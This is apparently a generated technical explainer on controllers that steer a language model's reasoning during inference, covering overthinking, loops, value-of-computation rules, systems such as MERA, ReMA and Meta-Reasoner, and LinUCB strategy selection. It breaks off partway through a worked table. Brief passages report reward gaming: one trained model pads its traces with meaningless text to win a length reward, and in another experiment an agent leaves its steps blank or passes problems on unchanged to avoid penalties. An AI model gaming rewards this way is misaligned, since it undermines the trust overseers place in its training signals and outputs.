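# Steering a language model's reasoning during inference with a separate controller

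## Object-level reasoning, meta-level control and the loop between them

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Steering that reasoning during inference, when the trained model is working on a problem, requires a second component called the controller. The controller reads the unfinished text of the first model, the reasoner, and decides whether it should carry on, go back, start again, check a step, or stop and answer. The controller may be another language model, a small classifier or a few lines of code with a fixed rule. In practice, it sits in the ordinary code that wraps around a model and governs each call to it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness.

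A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. The text a reasoner writes before its answer is called its trace, or chain of thought. Researchers usually split a trace into steps at blank lines, so a step is roughly a paragraph. Traces tend to be long. The six models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged 8,281 tokens of reasoning per answer on problems in mathematics, science and programming.

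Each token a model generates requires another pass through the network. The computation used this way is called inference-time compute, as opposed to the compute used in training. A budget caps it by limiting the number of tokens, steps or model calls allowed for one problem. Reasoning models write so much because more inference-time compute often improves their answers. But the reasoner also uses the trace for its intermediate work, and a mistake there remains in the input for everything it writes afterwards.

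### How reasoning goes wrong without supervision

Overthinking means continuing to reason after further reasoning has stopped helping. To measure it, Guan and colleagues cut finished traces off after successive steps and had the model answer 16 times from each cut, which gives a curve of accuracy against length for each trace. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the curve first reached its highest point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below that point. A controller could not save all of those tokens or recover all of that accuracy, because Guan and colleagues located each peak in hindsight using the correct answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

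*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but keeps a correct answer, from harmful overthinking, which loses it. Guan and colleagues found that on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 61.4% and 16.98 points. For controller design, the variation between attempts may matter more than these averages. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed by an average of about 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after the peak, a difference that a rule based only on the question cannot detect.

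A reasoner can also drop an approach that would have worked. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this under-thinking in *SteadyThought*. They test for it by resuming a line of reasoning that the model abandoned, suppressing words such as "wait" and "however" so that the model cannot easily change course again, and checking whether it reaches the right answer. They then trained four models to prefer the continuation that kept to the approach over the original one that abandoned it. Average token use fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose by 1.85 to 4.0 points.

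Peng and colleagues changed the switching itself and accuracy improved, which is better evidence than a count of switches. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found explicit changes of strategy 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones, but a hard problem would produce both the switching and the wrong answer. However, the continuations that Peng and colleagues preferred were all correct and usually much shorter than the text they replaced, so some of the gain may have come from those differences.

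Sometimes the reasoner gets stuck repeating itself. Repetition was a problem in early language models and faded as training data improved, but according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) it returned in severe form with reasoning models. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Loop rates ranged from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 in its thinking mode to 62.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These rates are close to the worst case, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, only one of the commercial systems ever looped. In loops of whole statements, the sentences began to repeat in meaning before they repeated in wording, so a controller that searched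 for duplicated text would detect these loops late.

The remaining failure is an early error that the reasoner carries forward. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had a stronger model label each step of a small reasoner's traces as valid or invalid, with human checks. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid fell in the first 30% of the trace. The reasoning that followed was long, plausible and consistent with the mistake. Yet when Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid step, more than 20% of the failed traces had at least one that reached the right answer.

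The 85% figure needs caution because it comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, and because Zhu and colleagues express position as a fraction of the whole trace. Failed traces continue after the error, and the longer they continue, the earlier the error appears. Whether a model recovers from an error also depends on its training. Peng and colleagues started two untreated models from a wrong first line of reasoning, and they still reached the right answer in 13.2% and 23.5% of cases. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a much larger change from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. Recovery from a planted error rose from 7.8% to between 40% and 46%, counting only continuations with no explicit phrase of correction. Some models therefore already do part of a controller's work by correcting themselves, and the case for a separate controller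 is weaker where they do this well.

### Two levels, joined by monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary for one process overseeing another comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) wanted to explain how people manage their own learning, such as how a student decides that a fact needs no more study. They split thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which oversees it. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the state of the work, and through control it can start an action, let it continue or end it. They compare the two to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. Control brings back no information, so a system that controls needs a separate way to monitor.

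The meta-level contains a model of the object level, a kind of running simulation of it, but not the reverse. Without this asymmetry, neither level would be above the other, as in Nelson and Narens's example of two department chairmen discussing their departments.

When this framework is applied to language models, the reasoner is the object level and the controller is the meta-level. Monitoring is whatever the controller receives: the full trace, some internal signal, or a progress report, which is a short summary of the trace. An intervention is anything the controller does that changes how the reasoner continues. Nelson and Narens also describe arrangements with only monitoring or only control. A fixed token budget is control without feedback, since it cuts off the reasoner whether it is stuck or about to reach an answer. A program that scores traces but only stores the scores is what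 they call a "spylike" mechanism, because it receives information about the reasoner without influencing it.

Good control cannot make up for inaccurate monitoring. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item until they felt sure they would recall it perfectly, but then recalled 49% of the items. Their rule for when to stop studying was sensible, but they misjudged how well they had learned the items.

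Language models show a similar separation between the two flows. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models a set of questions and had them choose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right on most of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better, with a withdrawal rate 39.4 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But when it could ask for a hint before answering, it answered without one 98.6% of the time. That may have been a sound strategy, because taking a hint halved the credit. Cacioli also ran each model only once. Still, a model that can recognise a bad answer may not respond to it usefully, so a test of a controller has to measure both abilities.

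The word "metacognition" now often has a broader meaning than it does in this model. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find in *Metacognition in LLMs* that authors often use it for any reflection on an output or revision of it. The older, narrower sense is more useful to an engineer, who has to specify which signals pass from the object level to the meta-level and which pass back.

### When another step is worth its cost

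Nelson and Narens describe the channels between the levels, but a controller also needs a rule for choosing what to do. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, supplied one: a computation is worth doing when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The benefit is indirect, since thinking pays only through the better decision it leads to. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, set out the formula for this value of computation, or VOC. Slightly condensed, it reads:

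VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

Here c is a possible computation, such as one more step of reasoning, and b is the present state of belief. V(b) is the expected worth of the best action under that belief, which for a reasoner is the worth of the answer it would give if it had to answer now. The computation changes b into a new belief b′ that isn't known in advance, so E averages over the possibilities. The value of a computation is the expected worth of the best answer after it, minus the worth of the best answer before it and the cost of the computation. The rule is to pick the computation with the highest value, and to stop and answer when none has a value above zero.

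Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and running a check subtracts 0.02. If the current answer has a 60% chance of being right and the check would raise that to 70% on average, the check has a value of 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the reasoner should run it. If the check would only raise the chance from 95% to 96%, its value is −0.01, so the reasoner should answer without checking.

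The formula is weak because it looks only one computation ahead. A derivation may need five steps before it changes the answer, and each step judged alone then has a cost and no benefit. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation as the benefit of that computation together with the best continuation after it, minus the cost of the whole sequence. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever the short-sighted rule would continue computing, the best possible policy would too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. It also shows that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, certainty would add at most 0.4, so at a cost of 0.001 per step the average is at most 400 steps.

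All this assumes an agent whose decisions improve, on average, as it thinks, so the only reason to stop is the time and compute that more thinking uses. Language models break this assumption. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on GPQA Diamond with increasing token budgets. Accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 54.8% at 8,000 and 55.6% at 10,000, then fell to 53.1% at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, 2.84 correct answers turned wrong for every wrong answer that turned right. Stopping at 10,000 tokens would have been better than continuing to 16,000, even with unlimited time and compute.

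The harder problem is that a trace doesn't directly show the expected benefit. During training, De Sabbata and colleagues could estimate it as the amount by which a chain of thought raised the probability of the known correct answer. During inference, a controller has no known answer and must use the text or other signals to estimate whether the next step is likely to help.

### The loop, and one case worked through

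Most controllers follow the same cycle. The reasoner writes a step and pauses. The controller reads the question and the work so far, chooses an action from a fixed list, and intervenes unless the action is to continue. The reasoner then writes its next step with any intervention included in its input. The cycle repeats until there is an answer or the budget runs out. The reasoner may ignore some interventions, which only give advice, but it cannot undo those that take control, such as ending its reasoning and forcing an answer.

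Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, write the cycle as a sequence:

τ₀, a₁, τ₁, a₂, τ₂, …, a_T, τ_T

Each τ is a stretch of the reasoner's trace, and each a is a controller action that depends on the problem and everything earlier in the sequence. Wen and colleagues freeze the reasoner's weights while the controller learns. The reasoner pauses wherever a sentence ends a paragraph, and the controller picks one of four actions: continue, think more concisely, skip to the essential steps, or stop and conclude. Every action except "continue" adds a short piece of text to the trace. Wen and colleagues treat overthinking and underthinking as two forms of the same mistake, misjudging whether the next computation is worth the compute it uses. However, none of the four actions returns the reasoner to an earlier step, which some problems require.

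In the Game of 24, for example, the player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoner might begin with 13 + 9 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22.

From there the reasoner cannot reach 24, whichever two of the three remaining numbers it combines first and whichever of the four operations it uses. The nearest result is 22 + 10 ÷ 4 = 24.5, and the nearest whole number is 28. The mistake was the choice of first move, but nothing the reasoner has written is false. 13 + 9 does equal 22, and if the reasoner continues with 22 + 4 = 26 and 26 − 10 = 16, those lines are correct too. A checker that looks for false statements would pass every line. The trace after the first move resembles the coherent but doomed text that Zhu and colleagues found after early errors.

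A controller that reads the position after the first step should therefore send the reasoner back to the original four numbers. The value of computation supports the same choice. Another step from 4, 10 and 22 uses computation and cannot improve the answer, so its value is negative. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and a reasoner that starts afresh solves the puzzle half the time within ten steps. Going back is then worth at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is more than either continuing or giving up is worth.

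After backtracking, the reasoner tries 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. The controller lets it continue. The reasoner then computes 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, and the controller ends the reasoning. The full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

The controller's job is easier in this puzzle than in longer tasks. With three numbers left, a short program can try every combination and prove that the position is hopeless, and a tree search over all the moves would solve the game without any controller. The possible steps in a long proof or a large program can't be enumerated this way, so the controller has to estimate which lines are hopeless. If it wrongly judges 6, 9 and 13 to be hopeless, it makes the reasoner abandon a line two moves from the answer, and so causes the switching that Peng and colleagues trained their models to avoid.

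## Deciding whether the controller should be a separate component

In the Game of 24 example, the controller was separate from the reasoner, but a developer can also train the reasoner to do the controller's work. Wen and colleagues object that such training entangles reasoning with regulation and may disrupt the reasoner, and their own controller does not change the reasoner's weights. A third design uses one set of weights for both jobs but marks each piece of text as reasoning or control. The choice affects what a developer has to train, what access the controller needs, and how much of the work can be reused with a different reasoner.

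| Arrangement | What needs training | Access needed during inference | When a new reasoner replaces the old one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reasoner that regulates itself | The reasoner | An ordinary request | The developer repeats the training |
| One model with marked reasoning and control segments | That model, on traces with control statements added | An ordinary request | The developer builds new traces and repeats the training |
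| A separate reasoner and controller | The controller, and sometimes the reasoner too | A visible trace that the controller can pause and add text to | A controller that learned with a frozen reasoner may carry over, but needs testing again |

### Training the reasoner to regulate itself

De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt, in 2024, to train the value of computation into a model. Their *Rational Metareasoning* scores a chain of thought z, written for a question x with a known answer y, as follows:

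R = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ · length(z)

π is the probability that the model itself gives to the right answer, so the first two terms measure how much the chain helped. γ is the penalty for each token. The model wrote four chains for each training question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept the chains that scored above the average for that question, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

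They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any of its own reasoning chains that reach the right answer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 under STaR, and one with 3 billion wrote 171, compared with 223. Accuracy was 1.6 and 2.7 points higher, respectively, although the confidence intervals overlap. The smaller model also wrote about half as much on questions it could already answer without reasoning as on the others, so it had learned to adjust its length to the question as well as to write less overall.

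However, the formula scores only finished chains, not individual steps. A model can learn from it how much reasoning a type of question needs, but it isn't directly trained to notice when a particular attempt has failed. The chains were also very short compared with the 8,281 tokens that Guan and colleagues measured in recent reasoning models, so they had little room for long dead ends.

Some later work also makes the decision at the start. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose first token selects no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, the no-thinking and short-thinking modes were more accurate than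 the long one, which suggests that the model used them for easier problems. *When2Think* (2026) trains one model to choose whether to answer directly or deliberate, and how deeply to deliberate. But a choice made on the first token can't respond to the large differences between attempts at the same question.

In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control its own reasoning within the trace. At each step, the model reasons forward, criticises an earlier step or refines it. They first trained it on examples of these actions, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. The second stage partly reversed the effect of the first, raising the share of forward-reasoning steps from 65.4% to 73.4% and shortening the traces. When they added a reward for length, the model padded its traces with meaningless text. Their final version rewards length in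 right answers, penalises it in wrong ones, and starts half of the practice attempts just after a mistake. Forward reasoning fell to 54.0% of steps, and accuracy was 7.99 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.17 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter one. Trained self-regulation can therefore fade during later training unless that training also rewards it.

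Commercial models now have built-in control over how much they reason. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how deeply.

### One model that alternates between reasoning and control

MERA, the system that Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, built, keeps both jobs in one model but separates them in the text. Before its answer the model writes a sequence of pairs:

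(r₁, c₁), (r₂, c₂), …, (r_K, c_K)

Each r is a stretch of reasoning, and each c is a control statement that assesses the reasoning so far and directs what comes next. Each kind of segment has its own pair of tags.

Existing datasets had almost no control statements of this sort, so Ha and colleagues made their own from about 5,000 mathematics problems. When the reasoner produced a turning word such as "wait" or "alternatively", a second model took over. This model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was prompted to act as a monitor. It evaluated the reasoning and wrote a control statement, and then the reasoner continued. Each full sequence, with its final answer, became one training example.

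This procedure places control statements wherever the reasoner's output already contains a turning word. The confident, consistent text that Zhu and colleagues found after early errors may contain none. MERA's training data would then have no control statement where one would help most.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce the whole sequence, including the reasoning. The second is a version of GRPO that Ha and colleagues call control-segment policy optimisation, or CSPO. It splits the output into segments and gives each one a reward r, which is the sum of two scores. One is for using the tags correctly. The other is for how closely the control statement matches a reference statement in meaning, as judged by GPT-4o. The advantage of sample i, meaning how much better it did than the others in its group, is:

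Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four samples score 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, their advantages are about 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −1.6, so the update makes the first two more likely and the last less likely. Slightly condensed, CSPO maximises the average over all tokens of:

M · min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â) − β · D

ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clip limits how much a single update can gain by moving that ratio away from 1, and D penalises drift from a reference model. M is the mask that makes the method specific to control: it is 1 for tokens in control segments and 0 for the rest, so only control text earns or loses reward.

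The reward has no term for a correct final answer. CSPO teaches the model to write control statements like the reference ones, which presumably came from the 70-billion-parameter model, so their quality limits what the model can learn. The same weights produce the control and reasoning segments, so even with the mask, an update driven by control tokens can still change how the model reasons.

Ha and colleagues tested MERA on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

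| Size of reasoner | Accuracy before | Accuracy with MERA | Tokens before | Tokens with MERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 58.6% | 62.4% | 8,379 | 4,862 |
| 7 billion | 71.2% | 76.0% | 7,488 | 4,680 |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 79.8% | 7,316 | 3,864 |

MERA was more accurate and used fewer tokens than six other methods of shortening traces at every model size, but some of the accuracy gain may come from the length limit. On the AMC 2023 problems, from an American school competition, the unmodified 14-billion-parameter model averaged 7,925 tokens under a cap of 8,192, so the cap probably cut off many of its traces. MERA reduced the average to 3,109. The evidence outside mathematics is limited. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 to 2.8 points in law, engineering and physics, but each subject had 100 questions, so the gain was only two or three questions per subject.

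For the 7-billion-parameter model, the imitation stage accounted for 2.0 of the 4.8 points of accuracy gained and about two thirds of the tokens saved. Following it with ordinary GRPO added 1.5 points but made the traces longer, whereas following it with CSPO added 2.8 points and shortened them further. On AIME 2024, the number of control sentences fell from 44 to 17 per problem while their average length rose from 15 to 37 tokens, so the amount of control text hardly changed and nearly all the saving came from shorter reasoning.

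Ha and colleagues also compared MERA with two separate models taking turns, the setup they had used to build the data. The pair took 763 seconds per question on MATH and 1,340 on AMC 2023, while MERA took 171 and 369. The pair was also less accurate, by 3.1% on MATH and 5.3% on AMC 2023. The delay is a drawback of calling a second large model at every turning point. The accuracy gap is weaker evidence against separation, because MERA had been through two stages of training for control, while the separate controller appears to have had only a prompt. A fair test would train the separate controller as well.

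Replacing the reasoner takes a lot of compute under this design. The training examples contain the old model's reasoning, and the first stage teaches the new model to imitate all of it. Reusing these examples to train a stronger reasoner would teach it to reason like the weaker one, so it is safer to generate new traces and run both stages again.

### Two models that learn together

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, trained two agents, each a copy of the same language model. A meta-thinking agent π_h reads the question x and writes a plan m, and a reasoning agent π_l follows the plan to produce a solution y:

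P(m, y | x) = π_h(m | x) · π_l(y | x, m)

Training freezes one agent while it updates the other, then swaps them. Both earn their reward mainly from whether the final answer is right.

The most useful comparison for ReMA is with a single model trained by reinforcement learning to write a plan and then solve the problem, because the two differ mainly in whether the controller is separate. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, ReMA scored 26.73% against the single model's 25.58% with Llama 3 8B, 36.97% against 35.55% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 53.09% against 50.84% with Qwen2.5 7B. Separation therefore raised the average score by 1.15 to 2.25 percentage points but doubled the number of weights.

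Even that is fragile, because nearly all the improvement with Qwen came from two small tests. ReMA solved 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 23 of the 40 AMC 2023 problems, while the untrained model solved 2 and 19. On the other five benchmarks, ReMA averaged 58.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 59.5%. Wan and colleagues also had the models judge which of two answers was better. ReMA did better on average at this with Llama 3.1, but with Qwen it scored 70.22%, compared with 72.44% for the single model that plans first.

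In these experiments the meta-thinking agent finished its plan before the reasoning began and never read an unfinished trace, so the results are direct evidence about separate planning but only indirect evidence about separate control. Wan and colleagues also built a version in which the agents alternate over many turns. By default, the agents in that version share one set of weights and get a different instruction for each role, which makes it closer to MERA. Sharing weights avoided the delay of swapping models in and out of memory, and in a test on 133 problems the shared weights also learned faster than separate ones. Accuracy across the seven benchmarks rose by about 5%, but the method was very sensitive to the limits on turn length and number of turns. Under some settings the model collapsed into repetition or empty replies.

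Training the controller and reasoner together can also cause one to stop doing its share of the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found that ReMA's reasoning agent often left its steps blank, leaving the work to the meta-thinking agent, which led to wrong answers. After training, the reasoning agent's text had less effect on what followed than it had before. An instruction against trivial replies helped only a little. Freezing the reasoner prevents it from learning this behaviour. This is a better reason to freeze it than the concern that training will disrupt its reasoning, since MERA's accuracy rose when Ha and colleagues trained reasoning and control into the same weights.

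A related problem is that a small controller may learn not to intervene. In another of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the meta-thinking agent could break the problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged. An agent with 1 billion parameters soon passed every problem on unchanged, which was the easiest way to avoid penalties for bad formatting. An agent with 8 billion parameters varied its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

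### How well models monitor themselves

Ha and colleagues blame overthinking on the lack of any intrinsic monitoring mechanism. If models in general could not monitor themselves, that would be a strong reason to add a second model to do it. Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery tests whether they can, using 524 items in six areas. In five of the areas, it measures monitoring by the withdraw delta, which is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A model that withdraws both equally often scores zero, however cautious it is. Eight of the 20 models averaged 15 points or more, so the claim that models in general can't monitor themselves is false. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong.

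The ability varies by task even in the models that have it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.3 points on learning rules about invented words and 93.0 on the area that includes comparing quantities. On six items designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right. Those 17 models would have carried on confidently each time if they had been regulating their own reasoning.

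The sixth area, which offers optional hints, measures control. GPT-5.4 had a withdraw delta of 27.9 points but answered 98.6% of items directly. Gemma 27B had a delta of only 10.9 points but answered only 36.1% of items directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a delta of 31.6 points and requested a hint on 13.9% of items. The correlation between the two measures was 0.17, but with 20 models the interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, which is too wide to show that the abilities are independent.

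Cacioli describes the rankings by accuracy and by monitoring as largely inverted, but the reported correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta is 0.16, which suggests that the two are roughly unrelated. A stronger solver may still be worse at monitoring its own work, which is a risk for anyone replacing a self-regulating reasoner. In the calibration tests, the delta fell from 30.1 to 21.8 to 11.2 points across three Qwen models of increasing size, while in the GPT-5.4 family it rose with size.

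These results don't show that a separate controller would do better. Cacioli tested judgements of finished answers, most of them short, but a controller has to judge an unfinished trace. Also, a model that can detect its own mistakes may not be able to detect another model's.

To correct itself, a model must also locate and fix a mistake after noticing it. In *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026), people examined reasoning by Qwen-3 8B under ordinary prompts and under one that divides the work into planning, monitoring and evaluation. The paper's percentages imply about 43 errors with the ordinary prompts. The model openly recognised that something might be wrong in 22 of them, located the fault in 12 and improved its answer in 7. With the structured prompt it made about 24 errors, located the fault in 14 and improved its answer in 12. These numbers are small, and the same approach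 lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 8B, which isn't trained for long reasoning, from 80.71% to 69.55% on school mathematics problems. A vague sense that something is wrong may be enough to justify stopping, but an instruction to go back has to specify where, whichever component gives it.

### The access that a separate controller needs

A separate controller can intervene between steps only if it can read, pause and add to the unfinished trace. To backtrack, it must also delete everything after the chosen step. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can do all of this, because the trace is ordinary text in the model's input. As of late 2026, the main commercial interfaces do not allow it.

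Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, the developer can get a summary written by a different model, and newer Claude models return no reasoning text at all by default. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, and the developer must return it unaltered when the model is using tools. Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject prefilling, the most obvious way to insert text, in which the developer writes the beginning of the model's reply. Earlier models reject it while thinking is on. A controller that breaks the connection partway through a block of thinking can't resume it, because the encrypted copy arrives only at the end of the block.

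In 2026 Anthropic's interface also began returning an error if a developer changes the messages, tools or instructions that came before a block of reasoning, as *Preserved thinking* explains. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. It is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but it also stops a controller from steering indirectly by rewriting the conversation history to backtrack. The developer can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead of receiving an error. That may be harmless for a complete restart, but if the controller only needs to go back one step, it discards the good steps along with the bad.

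OpenAI likewise hides reasoning tokens and returns them only as opaque items. Developers can set the level of effort, choose a standard or a more expensive "pro" mode, and cap the output. The cap is a poor substitute for a controller that can tell the model to stop and answer, because a response that hits the cap may end before the model has written any visible answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar system, where each step of thought carries an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary.

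The restrictions can also prevent a controller from passing on the reasoning trace when it hands a hard problem from one model to another partway through. OpenAI's models can reuse earlier reasoning only within the same model family, and switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning.

An outside controller can still act between requests. It can raise or lower the effort level or, as in the first version of ReMA, write a plan in advance, which needs no access to the trace. While the model waits for a tool result, the controller can read what the model has done and add advice. Some newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls. The developer can choose to see summaries of these updates, but the model may skip writing them.

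Control at this coarser level can still be worthwhile. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents built on three frontier models an explicit procedure for deciding what work to do next. On four benchmarks, these agents beat agents without the procedure in every comparison at the main budget settings, and they often kept improving at budgets where the others had levelled off.

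## Giving the controller something to read: full traces, summaries and internal signals

A developer who runs the reasoner on their own machines has full access to its trace, but still has to decide what the controller should read. The controller can read the whole trace, the latest step, a written summary or, instead of the text, numbers that the reasoner produces while writing, such as its confidence in each token. This choice limits every later decision, because the controller can't respond to information missing from its input.

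| Input | What it keeps | What it loses | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole trace | Every statement, in order | Nothing written, though a weak controller may miss the line that matters | A language model has to read thousands of tokens |
| Latest step | The newest claim in full | Repetition, abandoned approaches and the starting position | Very little |
| Written summary | The main attempts and results | Exact wording, some figures and whatever the summariser overlooks | An extra model call for each summary |
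| Confidence scores | How sure the reasoner was at each token | What the tokens mean | Access to token probabilities, and a very small network |
| Internal representations | A compressed record of the meaning | Details that averaging removes, and any chance for a person to read the input | Access to the network's internals, and new training for each reasoner |

How much computation it takes to read the whole trace depends on the implementation. Guan and colleagues measured an average trace length of 8,281 tokens. If a trace of that length is divided into 100 equal steps, a controller that rereads it from the beginning after every step processes about 418,000 tokens, about 50 times the length of the trace. If the controller stores its computations for the text it has already read, it processes each token only once, for a total of 8,281.

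Reading only the latest step takes little compute but is often useless. In the Game of 24 example, the controller can't tell from the step 22 + 4 = 26 that the position was already hopeless. It can't detect a loop from a single step either. Summaries are a compromise, but they save less compute than they seem to because the summariser still has to read the long text.

### Meta-Reasoner's progress reports

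*Meta-Reasoner* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its controller on written summaries. In each round, the reasoner writes one step, and a language model condenses all the reasoning so far into a progress report. A second model converts the report into a list of numbers, and a short formula uses them to choose a strategy. The strategy goes into the prompt for the next step. A judging model then scores the reasoning, and the score adjusts the formula for later rounds.

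The reasoners were mostly ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o-mini, which wrote one step per request. Sui and colleagues could not attach the controller to OpenAI's o1 models because the interface did not let them break up the reasoning.

The summariser writes a report of about six or seven sentences. It is prompted to list the attempts so far and comment on recurring strategies, missed opportunities and promising approaches, so it does much of the diagnosis before the controller sees anything. If the summariser accepts an early mistake, its report will present the mistake as an established result, and the controller has no other text to check it against.

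The next stage loses more information. Sui and colleagues pass the report to text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This is useful for search, but in reasoning a small difference in the text can reverse the right decision. In the Game of 24, a reasoner with 6, 9 and 13 left is two moves from the answer, but with 6, 9 and 12 left it can't reach 24. Reports on these two positions could differ by a single digit, and their vectors would probably be almost the same, so the controller would tend to choose the same strategy for both.

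Sui and colleagues list seven strategies, each with the situation it is meant for:

| Diagnosis | Strategy |
| --- | --- |
| Progress is poor or the approach is not working | Start again and propose other approaches |
| An intermediate step contains a mistake | Go back to the point of the error |
| The approach is working | Continue, with specific suggestions |
| Results are ambiguous or conflict | Pause, clarify and reconcile them |
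| The reasoning has become convoluted | Break the task into smaller parts |
| An error may be spreading, or confidence in some part is low | Check the critical steps |
| The reasoning is going in circles | Return to an earlier good position and explore from there |

The menu has actions that Wen and colleagues' MetaCtrl lacks, such as going back and starting again. The reasoner receives all of them as advice in its next prompt, so a "backtrack" here is a request to reconsider earlier work.

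A language model wrote some of these strategies. Meta-Reasoner has a fixed version, which chooses from a menu of three or five strategies, and a dynamic version, which can also write new strategies during the task and add them to the menu. The dynamic version ended up with 14 different strategies on the Game of 24 and 21 on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require mathematical theorems.

### Choosing a strategy with LinUCB

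The formula that selects a strategy comes from web advertising and news. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) addresses how to choose which story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. The site could record whether a visitor clicked on the story it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on another. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system receives some information about the situation, picks one action and gets the reward for that action only. It has to balance using the action that looks best against trying others that may be better.

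Li and colleagues' solution is called LinUCB. It assumes that the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context vector x. For each action it keeps a list of weights, θ, and a matrix, A, that records how much evidence it has. It then picks the action with the highest score:

score = xᵀθ + c · √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the system tries the action in similar situations. The constant c weights the bonus, and Sui and colleagues set it to 0.2.

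To work through one choice, suppose the context has only two numbers, x = (1, 0.8). The first is always 1 and provides a baseline. The second measures how badly the reasoning has stalled, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that A is n times the identity matrix, so n stands for the amount of evidence about each action.

| Action | θ | n | Estimated reward | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
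| Continue | (0.6, −0.5) | 20 | 0.200 | 0.057 | 0.257 |
| Backtrack | (0.2, 0.2) | 5 | 0.360 | 0.115 | 0.475 |
| Restart | (0.1, 0.3) | 2 | 0.340 | 0.181 | 0.521 |

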